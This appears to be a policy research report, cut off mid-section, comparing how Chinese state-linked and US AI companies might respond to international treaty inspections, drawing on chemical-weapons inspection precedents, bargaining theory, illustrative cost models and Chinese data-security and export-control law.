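# Whether Chinese State-Linked AI Firms Would Accept Inspection Differently from US Firms

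## The companies, the inspections proposed and the kinds of evidence

On-site inspection is a common tool of arms control. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors enter private chemical factories in Britain, China, the United States and most other countries to check that the chemicals made there do not end up in weapons. Several researchers and advocacy groups have proposed an international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence. Most of their drafts would send inspectors into data centres, which house the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI systems, and some would also send them into the companies' laboratories.

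Such an agreement would need the United States and China above all. Companies run most of the leading AI projects in both countries, but the Chinese state owns some of China's outright, holds shares in others and can direct the rest. A "state-linked firm" is one that the Chinese state owns, part-owns, funds or can direct through Communist Party bodies or law, so the strength of the link varies from firm to firm. It is unclear whether the link would make Chinese firms more or less willing than American ones to admit inspectors, and whether a firm's wishes would matter much once the party-state (the Party and the government it directs) had decided.

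No AI treaty inspection has taken place, so there is no direct evidence of how either country's firms would respond to one. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, was still recommending that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which let parties to an agreement check each other's compliance. The research literature on verification is large but only partly useful here. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements and finds on-site inspectors in seven of them. Six also include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another state's request. But the paper assesses only technical feasibility and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions. Those frictions decide whether a company lets inspectors in, so the evidence has to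 come from neighbouring fields, of which chemical inspection is the best documented.

### How a routine inspection runs

Suppose a British factory used 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol last year. Ink makers use the liquid as a solvent, but chemists can also turn it into mustard gas, so the Chemical Weapons Convention lists it as a controlled chemical. A site that uses more than 10 tonnes of it in a year is open to inspection. The UK government's guide for plant managers, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes what happens next.

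The company declares its figures to a government office, the national authority, which sends them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. This makes the factory a declared facility, a site that a state has reported to the treaty body and so opened to routine inspection. A routine inspection is a scheduled visit to check that the declaration is true, and it implies no accusation. An OPCW algorithm selects sites based on the risk suggested by their declared data and the time since their last inspection. Inspectors visit British factories of this type every three or four years.

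The OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice, and the national authority telephones the company as soon as it hears. The British government has accepted each of the two to four inspectors beforehand. A British escort team meets them at the airport, checks their papers and sealed equipment, and stays with them throughout. At the factory, staff brief the inspectors for up to three hours, because they arrive knowing little about the processes used there. The inspectors then tour the site, which can include production lines, control rooms, laboratories, warehouses and disused buildings. They may question staff and read documents during the tour, but they do not operate the equipment.

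The most thorough part of the inspection is the records review, in which inspectors use three years of production logs, invoices, import papers and stock counts to calculate a mass balance. The opening stock, plus what the site made or bought, minus what it consumed, sold, discarded or lost, should equal the amount in the tanks now. If some of the chemical had been diverted to a weapon, the two figures would not match.

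Throughout the visit, the company can ask for managed access, which lets it cover or withhold sensitive items while still answering the inspectors' question. Staff may cover equipment, log off unrelated computers, or have inspectors pick one filing cabinet at random to open instead of opening them all. The UK government advises companies to use managed access sparingly because routine use makes inspectors suspicious.

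The team produces a draft report within 24 hours of finishing. The company can point out errors and business secrets before anyone signs it, and the escorts make sure the inspectors' hard drives are clean and no papers leave without the site's consent. Small discrepancies are common and harmless. But if records are missing or the company kept inspectors out of a building, the team may record an "uncertainty", which suggests to every other member state that Britain is in breach. The company faces prosecution under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996.

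Nobody in this sequence asks the company to agree to an inspection. Britain agreed when it ratified the treaty, Parliament made obstruction a crime, and British officials escort the inspectors to the site. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, which would be harsher because inspectors could go to any site in the country on 12 hours' notice and work around the clock for up to 84 hours.

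### What inspectors would examine in AI

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, which resembles the mass balance but tracks computation. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, a verifier checks the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. For example, a site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm jobs that used 7 million chip-hours, the operator could have hidden at most 200,000, which is 20 hours of work by the whole site.

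Serial numbers and stock lists establish how many chips there are. Power meters give an independent estimate of how hard the chips worked. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes them as one of six layers of verification. Job logs record who ran what and when. Training records, such as code, data and saved copies of a model, let a verifier re-run part of a declared job and compare the result. Interviews may reveal what the machines do not record, including chips at an undeclared site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff.

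Unlike thiodiglycol, which is the same substance in every tank, a single chip can answer a hospital's questions in the morning and train a prohibited model at night. To tell these uses apart, inspectors would have to look at software and data, which are often a firm's most valuable secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could do so after five years of serious effort, with purpose-built hardware that checks a computation without revealing it. Scher and Thiergart note that more access, such as physical inspection, can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Companies would therefore have to show inspectors more until the technology exists, and the proposals fall into three levels of intrusion.

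The mildest proposed inspection is a data-centre visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) contains a detailed plan for one, designed for American officials who enforce chip export controls. The company uploads its documents in advance, and inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against inventory records and take timestamped, geotagged photographs. They also verify the credentials of the people who receive them; in one past case, a defendant posed during an inspection as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Scher and Thiergart propose leaving security cameras behind so that chips cannot be moved unnoticed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Such a visit reveals how much computing power a firm has and where,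 but little about how the firm uses it.

A records audit goes further, covering job logs, power data and training records. A cloud company such as Alibaba or Amazon would expose its customers' activity as well as its own, and a model developer would expose parts of its method. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting this exposure by re-running sample jobs in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak information, but they call such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

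Whole-lab inspection is the most intrusive level. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access, and could read but not alter corporate communications, worklogs, code repositories and compute telemetry, the running record of what the chips are doing. They could also question employees and use AI agents to search the logs for violations. Choussat and Khoja argue that this needs no new technology, since AI companies already monitor themselves closely. They add that the loss of secrecy would be smaller than it seems, because a determined state can steal the secrets anyway.

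The argument from existing monitoring is fairly strong. The argument from theft is weaker, because a company that fears leaks still has good reason not to give a rival's government a login. Choussat and Khoja also write mostly about what would persuade Washington and Beijing, and hardly at all about what would persuade the firms. Their main precedent is the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases, which resembles counting chips more than reading code. As a precedent for a permanent presence, Scher cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, though those inspectors work for the plant's own government.

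### The Chinese companies

Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud company that develops the Qwen family of AI models. It reported that its cloud division's revenue from outside customers grew by 40 percent in the quarter to March 2026, and that AI products supplied 30 percent of that revenue. The company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, and its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. A group of insiders, the Alibaba Partnership, has special rights to nominate directors, according to Alibaba's *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results*.

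In June 2026 the Pentagon put Alibaba on its list of "Chinese military companies". *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026) reported that the list has 188 entries, ranging from state defence businesses to private technology firms. About two weeks later, Alibaba sued the Pentagon in federal court in California. In its complaint, Alibaba said American financial institutions dominated its shareholder base, according to CBS News' *Alibaba sues Pentagon over blacklist designation*. In a statement carried in the Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026), the company denied any part in military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology, firms and infrastructure between civilian and military use. It also called itself the main gateway to the Chinese market for many American businesses. These are a litigant's arguments for its own case, but Alibaba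 plainly has a lot to lose in the United States and will go to an American court to protect it.

Baidu, the search company behind the Ernie models and a large driverless-taxi service, is in a similar position. Its founder controls it, it is also registered in the Cayman Islands, and its shares trade on Nasdaq and in Hong Kong. Moon (2026) reported in *Pentagon adds Alibaba and Baidu to list of firms* that the Pentagon listed Baidu at the same time as Alibaba. Baidu also rejected the label. Both companies design their own AI chips but have bought many from the American firm Nvidia, so US export rules affect which chips are in their data centres.

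Huawei is unlisted and has no foreign shareholders to reassure. A trade union committee holds nearly all its shares on behalf of employees, and outsiders dispute what this means for control of the company. Its Ascend chips are the leading Chinese substitute for Nvidia's, and it sells telecoms equipment and cloud services across Asia, Africa, the Middle East and parts of Europe. The US government put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and has since cut it off from most advanced American technology. The threat of further sanctions would probably influence Huawei less than Alibaba.

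DeepSeek shows how quickly a state link can form. The company drew worldwide attention in early 2025 with a cheap and capable model, and until 2026 it was funded entirely by High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder Liang Wenfeng. Liang put 20 billion yuan into its first outside funding round, which raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion), according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. Other investors had to pay into a partnership that Liang manages, without voting rights. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that the only exception was China's state-backed AI investment fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights.

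A second round followed in the autumn, which TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) put at $15 billion. Company records listed two state-owned operators, China Mobile and China Telecom, among the new investors, alongside the internet company Tencent and many others, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The investment vehicle for this round holds 17.3 percent of DeepSeek. China Mobile supplied about 7.7 percent of the money, which amounts to roughly 1.3 percent of the company, too small a stake to give it control. Lazarus's *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (2026) described Liang as controlling nearly the whole firm even as the state's money arrived.

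DeepSeek's foreign exposure is through its chips and users. It trained its best-known early models on Nvidia hardware, and developers around the world download its models. Its owners will probably stay largely Chinese. The US government has barred American investors from backing Chinese AI companies since January 2025, and DeepSeek has reportedly hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing in Shanghai, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). If it lists only in Shanghai, American regulators could not threaten to delist it.

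China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom are state-owned, and the central government controls them through their parent groups. They run a large share of China's data centres and rent out AI computing, and China Telecom has trained large language models on Chinese chips. The New York Stock Exchange removed all three in 2021 to comply with a US presidential order, and their shares now trade in Hong Kong and Shanghai. Most of their customers are Chinese. State and private capital mix even in this group, since Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all bought shares in China Unicom's Shanghai-listed arm in 2017.

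One label thus covers both a company whose controlling owner would sign the treaty and a company that sues the Pentagon in California and has Wall Street investors. Outsiders also cannot readily tell which of these firms holds the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 1.12 million are Chinese-held but not traced to a particular company. Inspectors would depend on China's own declaration to know which companies to inspect.

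### The American companies

Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet are listed companies with shareholders around the world. They own many of the data centres where OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing. Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors can weigh a stated mission against profit. No state body controls any of the five. The US government is both a regulator and a customer for them, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon all sell cloud services to the Pentagon.

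The US companies have little commercial exposure to China. Microsoft and Amazon offer cloud services there through Chinese partners, Google closed its mainland search engine in 2010, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models there. Beijing therefore has much less commercial leverage over them than Washington has over Alibaba. Writers on verification tend not to discuss such differences. Scher, for instance, places OpenAI and DeepSeek in a single class of known, highly competent and generally law-abiding developers. That grouping is reasonable for designing inspections, but it doesn't address who would decide whether to admit inspectors.

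### Liking, consenting and refusing

"Accepting" inspection can mean liking the idea. Choussat and Khoja report that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a July 2026 appeal from AI company employees for international work on tools to pace automated AI development. Alibaba has a commercial motive to look open to Americans. Neither fact establishes how these companies would feel about a foreign official reading their code.

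A firm can consent to an inspection only if it has the legal power to do so. Chinese law, for example, contains approval clauses, which bar a company from handing data or records to a foreign authority unless a Chinese authority agrees. Whether a firm could refuse depends on its options and risks once its government has agreed to the inspection. The British chemical factory cannot refuse without risking prosecution. An American AI company might challenge the inspection in court, while China Telecom would be defying its controlling shareholder.

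It is easy to confuse a company's willingness to be inspected with what it is allowed or required to do. A Chinese company that refuses a foreign auditor may oppose the audit or may want to cooperate but be forbidden to, and an American company may admit inspectors willingly or only because it lost in court.

### The evidence available

Bargaining theory predicts when a firm's preferences tend to sway its government. Statutes and court rulings establish what companies may legally show or withhold, but much depends on how officials choose to apply them, especially in China. China's dealings with nuclear and chemical inspectors are the best evidence of how the state behaves under a treaty, but those inspectors mostly account for materials, which exposes less than reading code would.

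Cases in which foreigners asked to see Chinese companies' audit papers, exported goods or source code give more direct evidence about the firms themselves. In most of these cases, the request came from a single government that could threaten a penalty, such as removal from a stock exchange. A treaty body might not be able to make such a threat. Procurement contracts and ownership data bear on whether civilian computing can be separated from military work, and case studies of Chinese regulation bear on whether companies can bend the rules that apply to them. Public statements by officials and executives address AI inspection most directly, but they are also the easiest evidence to produce insincerely.

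## What bargaining theory predicts about firms and states

A company that dislikes inspection can try to change what its government agrees to, or it can obstruct the inspectors. Political scientists have written a good deal about the first and less about the second. Most of their work is about trade deals and weapons, so applying it to AI companies requires some extrapolation.

### Bargaining at home and abroad

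At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan pledged faster growth and the United States promised to lift its oil price controls. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) found that a faction in each government already favoured what foreigners were demanding, but would probably have lost the argument without the summit. Putnam therefore described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a leader negotiates with both foreign governments and domestic groups, and both must accept the deal.

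Putnam calls the domestic decision on an international agreement "ratification", in dictatorships as well as democracies, and includes informal decisions as well as votes. Trade unions in a debtor country, for instance, can defeat an austerity programme by refusing to cooperate with it. The deals that would survive ratification make up a government's "win-set", and two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

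Leaders with more autonomy from domestic groups have larger win-sets, meaning a wider range of deals they could get accepted at home. This makes it easier for them to sign an agreement, but it also weakens their bargaining position, because they cannot credibly say that a deal would be rejected at home. An American president, by contrast, can point to the 34 senators who could block a treaty. On this theory, Beijing should find it easier than Washington to commit its companies to inspection, but harder to use the companies' objections as a reason for narrower access.

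Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a government cannot deliver what it promised, as distinct from deliberately breaking its promise. After the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, Congress refused to abolish a customs rule that American negotiators had agreed to drop. China's treaty partners should worry less about this than America's would, though a government that can make a company admit inspectors can also make it shut them out. Cases in which Chinese companies kept out inspectors whom Beijing had approved would count against the prediction. They would need careful reading, since Putnam notes that a government may pass off a deliberate breach as involuntary.

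The theory also predicts differences between companies in the same country. Putnam expects multinational firms to be more receptive to foreign pressure because they have more to lose by offending foreigners. Alibaba, with its New York listing, should therefore be more receptive to inspection than China Telecom. Amazon and OpenAI have little business in China to protect, so they should be less receptive than Alibaba. Companies also lobby hardest when the burden falls mainly on them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, for fear of losing trade secrets. This does not establish that their lobbying decided the outcome.

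### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat domestic politics as secondary. They argue that domestic hawks can block a treaty only because of a more basic problem with monitoring. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side could exploit the information in a war or an arms race.

Their model gives the first requirement as an inequality. Leaving out the discount for future gains, a state will comply if

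[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect one that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side could offer for compliance, G is the gain from a successful programme and k is the cost of trying. With illustrative values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, the right-hand side is 5 and the left-hand side is 1 + 9τ, so τ must be at least 0.44, or a 44 percent chance of detection in each period.

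The second requirement sets a ceiling on openness, above which the monitoring state would do better by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal. If that ceiling corresponds to a 60 percent chance of detection, an agreement is possible at any chance between 44 and 60 percent. If it corresponds to 30 percent, no agreement is possible.

Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case of a low ceiling on how much inspection a state will accept. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not examine one activity without learning about the other. Iraq obstructed them even after it had suspended the programmes. By contrast, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles worked partly because American officials devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a plant was of the banned type without revealing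 the technical details of the permitted ones.

Coe and Vaynman contrast an open state, where civilian firms run the relevant sites, with a closed state, where the military runs them. The closed state has more to lose from inspection. The United States is close to the open type. China is politically closed, but companies run many of its AI sites, so it falls between the two. On this theory, Beijing would refuse inspection more often than Washington, and most firmly where AI computing shares a building or network with military or internal security work.

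But open states also refuse inspections. Britain opposed arms inspections between the world wars because they would have revealed how little war material it had. In the 1980s, American officials decided they could not accept the "anytime anywhere" inspections they had themselves proposed to the Soviet Union. The prediction is therefore one of degree. If Beijing resisted visits to isolated, harmless sites as strongly as visits to sensitive ones, the prediction would look wrong, because a general dislike of foreign inspectors would explain that resistance better.

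### Technologies that are hard to inspect

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 weapons technologies by distinguishability (how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use) and integration (how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology). Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and they learn more about activities outside the inspection's purpose when integration is high.

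Technologies with both problems fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone". They place five technologies there, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology, and found almost no arms control agreements covering them. The exception was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had major verification problems. Nuclear technology is also hard to distinguish, but it has few uses, so inspectors at a power reactor learn little about the rest of a country's forces. Chemical weapons are a mixed case because armies used them narrowly but the chemical industry is widespread. Companies pressed for limits on chemical weapons inspections to protect trade secrets.

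Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, though this is an extrapolation, and they recommend that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. In their appendix, they rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, but they leave both out of the main test. States had never seriously considered limiting these technologies, so including them would have made the theory look stronger than it is.

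*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) supports part of the pessimistic view. Arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check, and AI has no equivalent test for whether a system will cause harm. This is a strong objection to inspecting what a model can do, but a weaker one to counting chips or accounting for the hours they are used, which are physical quantities. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) agrees that arms control for AI in general is unlikely, but argues that states could control the development of superintelligence even with a less than ideal trade-off.

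States can also change how integrated the technology is. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations so that inspectors see less. The theory therefore predicts a difference between China and the United States only if one mixes civilian and military computing more than the other. A working agreement with intrusive inspection of a dead-zone technology would be strong evidence against the theory, as would a state refusing access to separated civilian data centres as firmly as to mixed ones.

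### A simple model of acceptance

None of these theories includes a separate decision by the company about inspection, so a small model helps. A firm gains from inspection if the market access it keeps, or the penalty it avoids, is worth more than the secrets and working time it loses. American companies had similar concerns about chemical inspection, which FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* lists as trade secrets, legal liability, effects on trade and the cost of compliance. A state permits inspection if its gain, such as restraint by its rival, exceeds its military and political exposure.

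The numbers below are illustrative and are not estimates for any real company or country. Each row separates the firm's costs from the state's.

| Who is willing | Firm's gain minus cost | State's gain minus cost | Both must agree | State can compel the firm | Firm can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 − 6 = 4 | 12 − 7 = 5 | Inspection | Inspection | Inspection |
| Only the firm | 10 − 6 = 4 | 12 − 20 = −8 | No inspection | No inspection | No inspection |
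| Only the state | 3 − 6 = −3 | 12 − 7 = 5 | No inspection | Inspection | Depends on the court |
| Neither | 3 − 6 = −3 | 12 − 20 = −8 | No inspection | No inspection | No inspection |

A Chinese company with American investors could be in the second row. It would like to admit inspectors and keep its stock listing, but its government fears what the inspectors would see. An American AI developer with no Chinese customers could be in the third row if the US government wanted a treaty more than the developer did.

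If the state can compel the firm, the firm's preferences don't affect the outcome, and the state's column determines the result in every row. A right to sue changes only the third row. Suppose the firm has a 40 percent chance of persuading a court to block the inspection. Suing would save it 1.2 on average (40 percent of 3), so it will sue if the case costs less than that. The state's expected gain falls from 5 to 3, before its own legal costs, and it would still sign. But its treaty partner now has only a 60 percent chance of getting the inspection it bargained for, and Putnam predicts that such a partner will demand better terms. American companies can bring such suits, although their chances depend on how Congress writes the law.

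The model therefore predicts that a right to sue makes it less certain that American firms will accept inspection, while Chinese firms' acceptance depends mostly on the Chinese government. It does not predict that Chinese firms will be less willing than American firms.

### When the firm's preference still matters

A state that can compel its companies may still care about their losses. Suppose it accepts inspection when its own net gain plus w times the firm's is positive, where w is the weight it gives the firm's interests. If w is 0.5 and the firm would lose 3, the state subtracts 1.5 from its own net gain. It therefore accepts inspection if its own net gain is 5 but refuses if it is 1. The firm's interests can change the decision only when the state would otherwise be close to indifferent.

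State ownership makes it harder for China Telecom to refuse an order, but it also makes the company's losses partly the state's own, which raises w. A private company has to raise w by lobbying, and how well that works in China is a separate question. Foreign governments can test whether w is above zero by aiming a threat or an offer at particular companies and watching whether Beijing changes its position. Putnam similarly proposed checking how often governments aim concessions at the domestic groups that could tip a decision.

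The firm also matters when the state relies on it for information. Its engineers know which secrets an inspector could learn from a job log, and officials may not. In the table's third row, the state's true exposure is 7. If the firm persuaded officials that it was 13, they would refuse a deal worth 12. Something similar happened in the Soviet Union, where the armed forces helped delay a deal by warning for years that inspection would endanger the country. According to Coe and Vaynman, the political leadership eventually concluded that the military was mostly protecting itself from embarrassment, and then accepted inspections.

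Finally, some inspections need willing help on site. Inspectors can read serial numbers in a data centre even if the host is uncooperative, but to audit training records they need staff to explain what the records mean. In the earlier example, monitors needed a 44 percent chance of detecting a cheat. If slow answers and missing staff cut their chance from 60 to 40 percent, the agreement would no longer deter cheating, even if nobody had formally refused anything. The engineers would be in the same position as the workers in Putnam's trade union case. The firm's attitude therefore matters more as inspection becomes more intrusive, and most of all in whole-lab inspection. However, preparation can reduce what the firm stands to lose. OTA, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, concluded in 1993 that chemical companies could reduce the risk to their trade secrets by preparing in advance.

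### States are not single actors

The model treats each state as one decision-maker that places a single value on inspection, which Putnam would reject. He wrote that the word "state" should take a plural verb, because officials disagree on nearly every important issue. A Chinese trade ministry might value inspection at 9 because it would bring access to foreign chips, while a security agency might value it at −4. The sum is 5, as in the table's third row, but if the security agency had a veto, there would be no inspection. American agencies could be divided in the same way.

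This objection is serious, but using the number for whichever body can block the deal partly answers it. That body is often hard to identify from outside, particularly in China. A single person may also be able to block the deal, since Putnam gives the chief negotiator a veto too. In 1919 Woodrow Wilson refused a version of the Versailles Treaty that the Senate would probably have ratified.

Internal division can sometimes make agreement easier. At Bonn, foreign demands helped factions that were losing at home, and a Chinese company that wanted inspection could find allies in a ministry. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political upheaval can lead rivals to begin arms control. When a rival's politics become unpredictable, a state that had expected cheating may decide that a deal with heavy monitoring is worth the risk. If Beijing or Washington refuses inspection, that position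 may therefore change by the time the officials responsible leave office.

The model would be wrong if Chinese companies often admitted foreign inspectors against Beijing's wishes, or refused them when Beijing wanted them admitted. The claim about foreign exposure can be tested only where Beijing left the choice to the companies. If Alibaba and China Telecom responded the same way in those cases, despite having very different amounts to lose abroad, market access would matter less than the model assumes.

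## What Chinese law and Party control let a company show to foreigners

A Chinese company usually needs permission from a Chinese authority before it can show its records to a foreign inspector. This requirement comes from several laws that the national legislature passed or revised between 2017 and 2024. Their drafters were thinking of foreign prosecutors, regulators and spies, so it is often unclear how the rules would apply to inspectors sent by a treaty body to examine AI companies.

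| Law | What it requires or forbids | Who can give permission | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law (2017) | Organisations and citizens must assist intelligence work and keep it secret | Not applicable | Up to 15 days' detention for obstruction, or prosecution |
| International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law (2018) | No evidence or help for a foreign criminal case without consent | A competent authority, usually reached through the Ministry of Justice | None of its own |
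| Data Security Law (2021) | No data stored in China for foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without approval | A competent authority that the law does not name | Up to 5 million yuan and loss of licences |
| Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | The same rule for personal information | The same | Up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of annual turnover |
| Counter-Espionage Law (revised 2023) | No illegal supply to foreigners of documents or data bearing on national security or interests | No approval procedure | Fines and detention; under the Criminal Law, long prison terms or, in extreme cases, death |
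| State Secrets Law (revised 2024) | No unauthorised disclosure of state secrets; official bodies must also protect "work secrets" | The responsible authorities, under secrecy rules | Discipline or prosecution |

The most important provision would probably be the Data Security Law's ban on giving data to foreign courts or law enforcement without Chinese government approval. American officials checking exported chips would count as law enforcement, but an international inspectorate is neither a court nor a police force. Whether the ban applied to it would depend on how Chinese officials read the law or on what the inspection treaty provided. The same article requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties China has joined, so a treaty would give them a legal ground for approval.

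A fine of 5 million yuan (about $700,000) would be trivial for Alibaba, but officials can also suspend a company's business, revoke its licences and fine the responsible managers personally. The penalty for mishandling personal information is much larger. A fine of 5 percent of turnover would be 50 billion yuan for a company with a turnover of 1 trillion yuan, which is roughly Alibaba's size.

The 2018 law is narrower because it covers only criminal cases. It would matter if inspectors found a violation and another country then wanted to prosecute someone for it. China's Securities Law also has an approval clause, which was central to the long dispute over Chinese companies' audit papers.

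The espionage and secrecy laws are harder for a company to work with, since it cannot simply apply for clearance and wait. Before 2023, the definition of espionage centred on state secrets and intelligence. That year's revision added other documents, data and materials that bear on national security or interests, without defining "interests". An engineer who explains a job log to an inspector therefore cannot be sure which answers are safe. Work secrets cause a similar problem. These are matters that arise in official work and are not state secrets, but would still do some harm if disclosed. A cloud company that hosts a city government's systems may hold such material without knowing it.

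China's National Intelligence Law does not forbid a company to show anyone its records. But it lets intelligence agencies ask the company for help, such as a report on what inspectors looked at, and it obliges staff to keep the request secret. Inspectors would therefore have to give less weight to staff interviews and more to chip counts and power data.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Since January 2025, regulations on network data have let companies assume that their data is not "important data", a category with strict export rules, unless an authority has notified them or announced publicly that it is. This makes compliance easier for ordinary exporters, but it also means that an official could turn a training log into important data with a single notice.

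An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article on AI. The article sets no detailed duties for companies, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. Legislators have a comprehensive AI law on their work plan but have published no official draft. Such a law would be the natural place to name an authority for foreign inspections.

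Beijing has also begun to object formally to foreign investigations. In August 2026 the Ministry of Justice found that the EU had exercised improper extraterritorial jurisdiction in a subsidy investigation of the retailer JD.com, according to a Shenzhen trade bulletin (深圳市商务发展促进中心, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报*, 2026). The ministry can make such a finding regardless of what the company wants. But the EU was acting alone and under its own law, and Beijing could hardly make the same objection to an inspection it had agreed to by treaty.

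### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed additions to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The consultation closed on 15 November. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies from the day of the announcement until the revised catalogue takes effect.

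The magazine writer Rong (荣, 2026) describes the technical annex in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. The annex restricts the core technology of a large model if training took at least 10^26 operations, if the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The controls on clusters start at 10,000 accelerator chips and cover fast connections between chips, fault-tolerant training and the scheduling of communications. Inspections under a treaty on advanced AI would probably focus on the same models and clusters.

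Some technologies would be off limits to foreigners altogether. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

According to Rong, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 both exceed the parameter limit. The draft exempts technology that a company has already made public. This helps DeepSeek, which has published the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Baidu has kept ERNIE 5.0 closed, so it cannot use the exemption. But the exemption covers only what DeepSeek has published, and inspectors would also want training logs and internal code.

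Showing such things to an inspector probably would not count as an export. Companies must register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad, come under foreign control, or meet any other condition the ministry specifies by notice. An inspector who reads code on a screen in Hangzhou acquires neither ownership nor a licence, so the company could be required to register only if the ministry specified such visits by notice.

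In an interview that state television published, 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson gave a more general test, which is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to abroad. Counting chips would not transfer any technology. Reading weights or cluster designs on site probably wouldn't either, although a skilled engineer could go home remembering much of a cluster's design. Copying the files to a treaty body's headquarters would be an export, and so would sending sample jobs to the trusted data centre that Scher and Thiergart suggest, if it were outside China.

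China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers military and dual-use items, and it treats supplying a controlled item to a foreigner as an export even inside China. American export rules take a similar approach. If Beijing added model weights to the law's control lists, a foreign inspector's visit to a company in Hangzhou could require a licence.

A company seeking a licence to export restricted technology must obtain a letter of intent from the provincial commerce authorities before it makes any binding commitment, according to Covington's *China revises catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export* (2023). It would therefore need the letter before signing an inspection agreement that covered such technology.

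The draft is also quite flexible. The spokesperson said it does not cover use of a model through programming interfaces, websites and apps, so foreign inspectors could test a restricted model's behaviour from abroad even though its weights could not leave China. 央视新闻 also lists activities that would get automatic licences, including open-source releases, joint research using foreign resources and work on international standards. Adding treaty inspections to that list would take very little drafting. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China proposed in 2025, would get extra help with the exports needed to share technology and write rules together.

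### What the Party and the state can order

The state can also direct a company from inside, and here Alibaba and China Telecom differ a lot.

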